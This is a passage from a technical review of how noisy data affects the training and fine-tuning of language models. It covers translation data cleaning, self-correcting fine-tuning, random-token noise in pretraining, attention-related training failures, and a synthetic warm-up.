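| TranslateGemma (12 billion) | BLEU | 25.0 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| TranslateGemma | COMET | 89.6 | 87.3 | 90.0 |

Cleaning the Belarusian data added 2.0 BLEU points for NLLB, 3.6 for Gemma-4 and 4.4 for TranslateGemma. Each gain is larger than the loss in Llama-2 when 40% of the targets were unrelated to their sources. The faults in the Belarusian data are less extreme than unrelated targets, but they are systematic, and a model can learn to mix Russian and Belarusian as a style.

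With the unfiltered data, TranslateGemma's BLEU score rose by 3.3 points, but its COMET score fell by 2.3. The model probably learned the wording of the sources, which raised word overlap even as translation quality, as measured by COMET, declined.

Part of the gain from cleaning comes from matching the test set, whose translations use the official spelling. The cleaning program changed or removed text in the alternative standard, which some Belarusians use by choice. The team ran no significance tests and warns that nobody has checked how well COMET works for Belarusian.

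Pilinka and colleagues argue that language models gain about twice as much from cleaning as dedicated translation models. This may be true, but their only dedicated model was also about a quarter of the size of the language models, and they updated all its parameters while training only small added matrices for the language models.

Fine-tuning can weaken some of a language model's abilities even when the data is good. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) finds that training on parallel data alone erodes abilities that are useful for translation, and that mixing in monolingual text preserves them. A drop in quality after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of noise unless there is a clean run for comparison. TranslateGemma includes a clean run, which scored slightly above the original model on COMET.

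Cleaning doesn't always help this much. *Mitrasamgraha* (2026) describes a Sanskrit translation dataset of about 390,000 pairs. The researchers flagged suspicious pairs with simple rules, translated the source texts with three other systems, and removed a pair if its reference resembled none of the three translations. This raised a fine-tuned NLLB model's score by 5.0 on GEMBA, in which a language model grades the translation, but by only 0.5 on chrF, and it did not improve BLEURT. A filter like this can also discard good but unusual translations, which may be a drawback for classical literature.

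Many developers now avoid crawled pairs and have a stronger model write the targets. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google did this with Gemini. For each language pair, the team sampled a million source passages and had the model translate each one twice, once greedily and once with some randomness. An automatic quality score then helped identify the passages that would gain most from a more compute-intensive method, which generates 128 translations and uses the score to choose among them. A further check removed badly formatted output. Misaligned pairs should be rare in such data. The remaining noise consists of errors that the scoring model does not detect, which may well be systematic.

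### Using the model to find bad answers

A pretrained model already knows something about the answers, so it can help to check its own training data. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, built a method on this idea:

1. The model answers each training question directly, and again after several rounds of reasoning and self-criticism.
2. A checker compares both answers with the given one and marks the example as suspect if they disagree.
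3. The model answers the suspect questions again, with similar trusted examples in the prompt, and a reviewing step combines the results into a new answer.
4. The method keeps the half of the new answers that the model was most certain of, and fine-tunes on those and the trusted examples.

They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of questions. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

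| Share of wrong training answers | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65.3 | 59.5 | 68.2 |
| 50% | 65.3 | 47.5 | 68.0 |
| 70% | 65.3 | 37.3 | 67.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy answers gave worse results than no fine-tuning, even at 30% noise. RobustFT's score fell by less than a point between the lightest and heaviest noise, so it seems to have replaced most of the bad answers.

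The five tests involve questions and classification, and the method may be much harder to apply to translation. Two correct answers to a multiple-choice question are identical, but two correct translations rarely are, so the checker would need to judge whether they mean the same thing. Summaries are harder still, because an unsupported date is a tiny part of an otherwise good summary.

The need for such a method may also be smaller in translation. On PubMedQA, where the possible answers are yes, no and maybe, the score after ordinary fine-tuning fell from 66.4% at 30% noise to 36.7% at 50%. On Drop, where the answer is usually a number or a phrase from a passage, it fell only from 85.3% to 78.6%. This fits the pattern that noise does more harm when there are few possible wrong answers, so that each one appears often, although the tests differ in many other ways.

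For summarisation, *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) deliberately uses faulty text. Several language models summarise the training documents, and GPT-4o marks each phrase that the document does not support. Fine-tuning then combines the clean summaries with a penalty on the marked phrases. The study compares three penalties: raising the loss on those phrases, lowering their probability directly, and training a model on the bad text and then subtracting what it learned. Goyal and Durrett's method of ignoring unsupported words stops a model from learning them, while these penalties can also reduce a tendency that the model picked up earlier. This matters when nobody can redo the model's pretraining. However, if GPT-4o marks a correct phrase by mistake, the model learns to avoid it.

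### Random text in pretraining

Crawled text often contains pages that decode into gibberish. To study the effect of such noise, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 8 billion tokens of web text, adding sequences of random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

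The rise was far larger in Peng and Jin's GPT-2 run, partly because the noise was heavier, but also because the model had to reserve probability for noise at every step. Ru and colleagues kept the random text in separate sequences. A few tokens are enough to identify such a sequence as gibberish, so the model can assign little probability to noise after a normal beginning.

Most of the remaining damage probably occurs because random sequences take up training steps that could have gone to clean text. We can check this using figures from *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* by Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), who trained a 160-million-parameter model on web text and replaced whole sequences with random tokens.

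| Noise share | Training steps | Loss on clean text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 3.627 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 3.818 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 3.656 |

Replacing half the text with random sequences raised the loss by 0.19. After training for twice as long, the noisy model had processed about as much clean text as the clean model had in 10,000 steps, and its loss was only 0.03 higher. Random sequences on this scale therefore mainly increased the computing time needed to reach a similar quality.

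Ru and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a model might ignore the noise. Let p_c be the typical probability that a cleanly trained model gives a token of normal text, and p_n the probability that it gives a random token. Suppose the model must give up k units of probability on normal text to gain one unit on noise. Learning the noise lowers the total loss only if

r > k · p_n / p_c

where r is the added-noise ratio. For example, take p_c as 0.05, p_n as 1 in 50,000 and k as 1,000. The right-hand side is then 0.4, so the best model would ignore the noise until it reached 40% of the clean data. Random text is so hard to predict that k should be large. The argument describes the model with the lowest possible loss, and Ru and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out what happens during training.

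They also warn that a low loss doesn't guarantee good results on later tasks. Their evidence is limited to four text-classification tasks, where they tested simple classifiers trained on top of the finished models. Accuracy averaged 71.2% for the clean model and between 71.1% and 71.3% for models trained with 1%, 5% or 20% uniformly random tokens.

Average accuracy dropped to 69.8% with a different kind of noise, where the random tokens came mostly from a narrow range of the vocabulary. It dropped even though this noise is easier to learn and the model's loss on clean text was lower than with uniform noise. With a slightly more complex classifier the drop disappeared (71.1% against 71.0% for the clean model), so the useful information was probably still present in a form that the simplest classifier could not use.

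Ru and colleagues propose training the classifier so that small random changes to its input barely affect its updates. This raised the noisy model's score from 69.8% to 70.7%, but it also raised the clean model's from 71.2% to 71.9%, so the method is more a general improvement than a remedy for noise.

None of these tests involved translation, but *Just Go Parallel* (2025) mixes translated text into a language model's training data and then filters it with an automatic quality score. Filtering improved English–Chinese translation significantly and English–Indonesian slightly, and did not help the other directions. The study concludes that models at that scale are "quite resilient to noisy data". The filtered model also trained on slightly less text, which may have hidden part of the benefit of filtering.

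### Noise that makes training fail

Ru and colleagues drew random tokens from the whole vocabulary and saw no instability, even with 20% noise. Real gibberish often uses only a small part of the vocabulary, as in the strings of digits and letters that computers use as file identifiers. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) therefore inserted tokens from small sets, of as few as five tokens, at random points in normal documents. They did see instability.

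Each setting was run with 20 random seeds, and a run counted as failed if its loss jumped and stayed high. No run without noise failed. With a 540-million-parameter model, no run failed at a noise share of 30%, and every run failed at 70%. Smaller sets of noise tokens caused more failures, whether the tokens were common or rare.

Larger models failed more often, mainly because they had more layers. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters failed in three of 20 runs with only 5% noise. In fine-tuning, by contrast, noise harmed larger models less. Fine-tuning makes small changes to a network that is already stable, so failure is less likely.

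The failures show up in attention, where the network scores how relevant each earlier token is and then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. If a score becomes extremely large, nearly all the weight goes to one token and training becomes unstable. In the noisy runs, instability began once the largest score passed about 1,800, compared with about 4,000 in runs that failed because the learning rate was too high. Developers could use this difference to tell whether noise or the learning rate is causing a failure.

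QK-layernorm, a known technique, rescales the query and key vectors that produce attention scores. It prevented every failure, even at 70% noise. Cleaning the data still gave better models, because the noisy runs that did not fail had a higher loss on the clean tokens.

The noise in these experiments was deliberately extreme. Zhang and colleagues scattered it through every document, whereas a real file identifier is a short, unbroken string in an otherwise normal page. The experiments therefore show that these failures can happen, but the measured rates are a poor guide to how often they happen in practice.

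### A synthetic warm-up

Guo and colleagues tried to make the model itself less sensitive to noise. Before ordinary pretraining, they trained it briefly on meaningless sequences generated by 1,000 small recurrent networks with random, untrained weights. Each network chooses its next token using a running summary of the tokens so far, so the sequences contain patterns that a model can learn.

For a model with a billion parameters, the warm-up took 65 million tokens. With 15% noise in the pretraining text, the model then needed 49% fewer tokens to reach the final loss of an ordinary model. The ordinary run used about 1.6 billion tokens, so the reduction is still about 45% after counting the warm-up.

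They used three artificial kinds of noise and one natural kind:

- replacing whole sequences with random tokens
- shuffling the tokens inside windows of 32
- replacing stretches of 5 to 20 tokens with random ones
- real web pages that another language model found hard to predict, many of them listings, advertisements and boilerplate

The warm-up lowered the loss in every case. For the web pages, the gain was larger on the noisy part of the corpus than on the clean part.

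The warm-up also helped on clean text, so not all of the gain is resistance to noise. In the billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 114 to 77 without added noise and from 160 to 94 with 15% noise. The gain may also shrink with longer training. In the smaller model, at 50% noise, the warm-up lowered the loss by 0.057 after 10,000 steps and by 0.031 after 20,000. Commercial models train on thousands of times more text than these models, so the 49% saving may not carry over to them.

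To find the reason, Guo and colleagues examined the models' attention. They corrupted half the tokens in some test passages and measured how much of the attention at each corrupted position went to earlier corrupted positions. A high share suggests that the model is using noise to predict noise. In models without the warm-up, this share grew during noisy pretraining. In models with the warm-up, it started higher, fell below that of the other models within 2,000 steps, and stayed lower. The difference was mostly in the later layers.

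The warm-up therefore changes what the model learns afterwards rather than teaching it to ignore noise in advance, since the model's attention to noise is higher at the start. Guo and colleagues also trained models on sequences that kept the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples from the artificial text but lost its longer patterns. These sequences brought almost none of the benefit, so the longer patterns seem to matter.

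The attention result is a correlation, so lower attention to noise could be a by-product of a better model rather than the cause of the improvement. Changing the attention directly, for example by blocking it between corrupted tokens during training, would test this.
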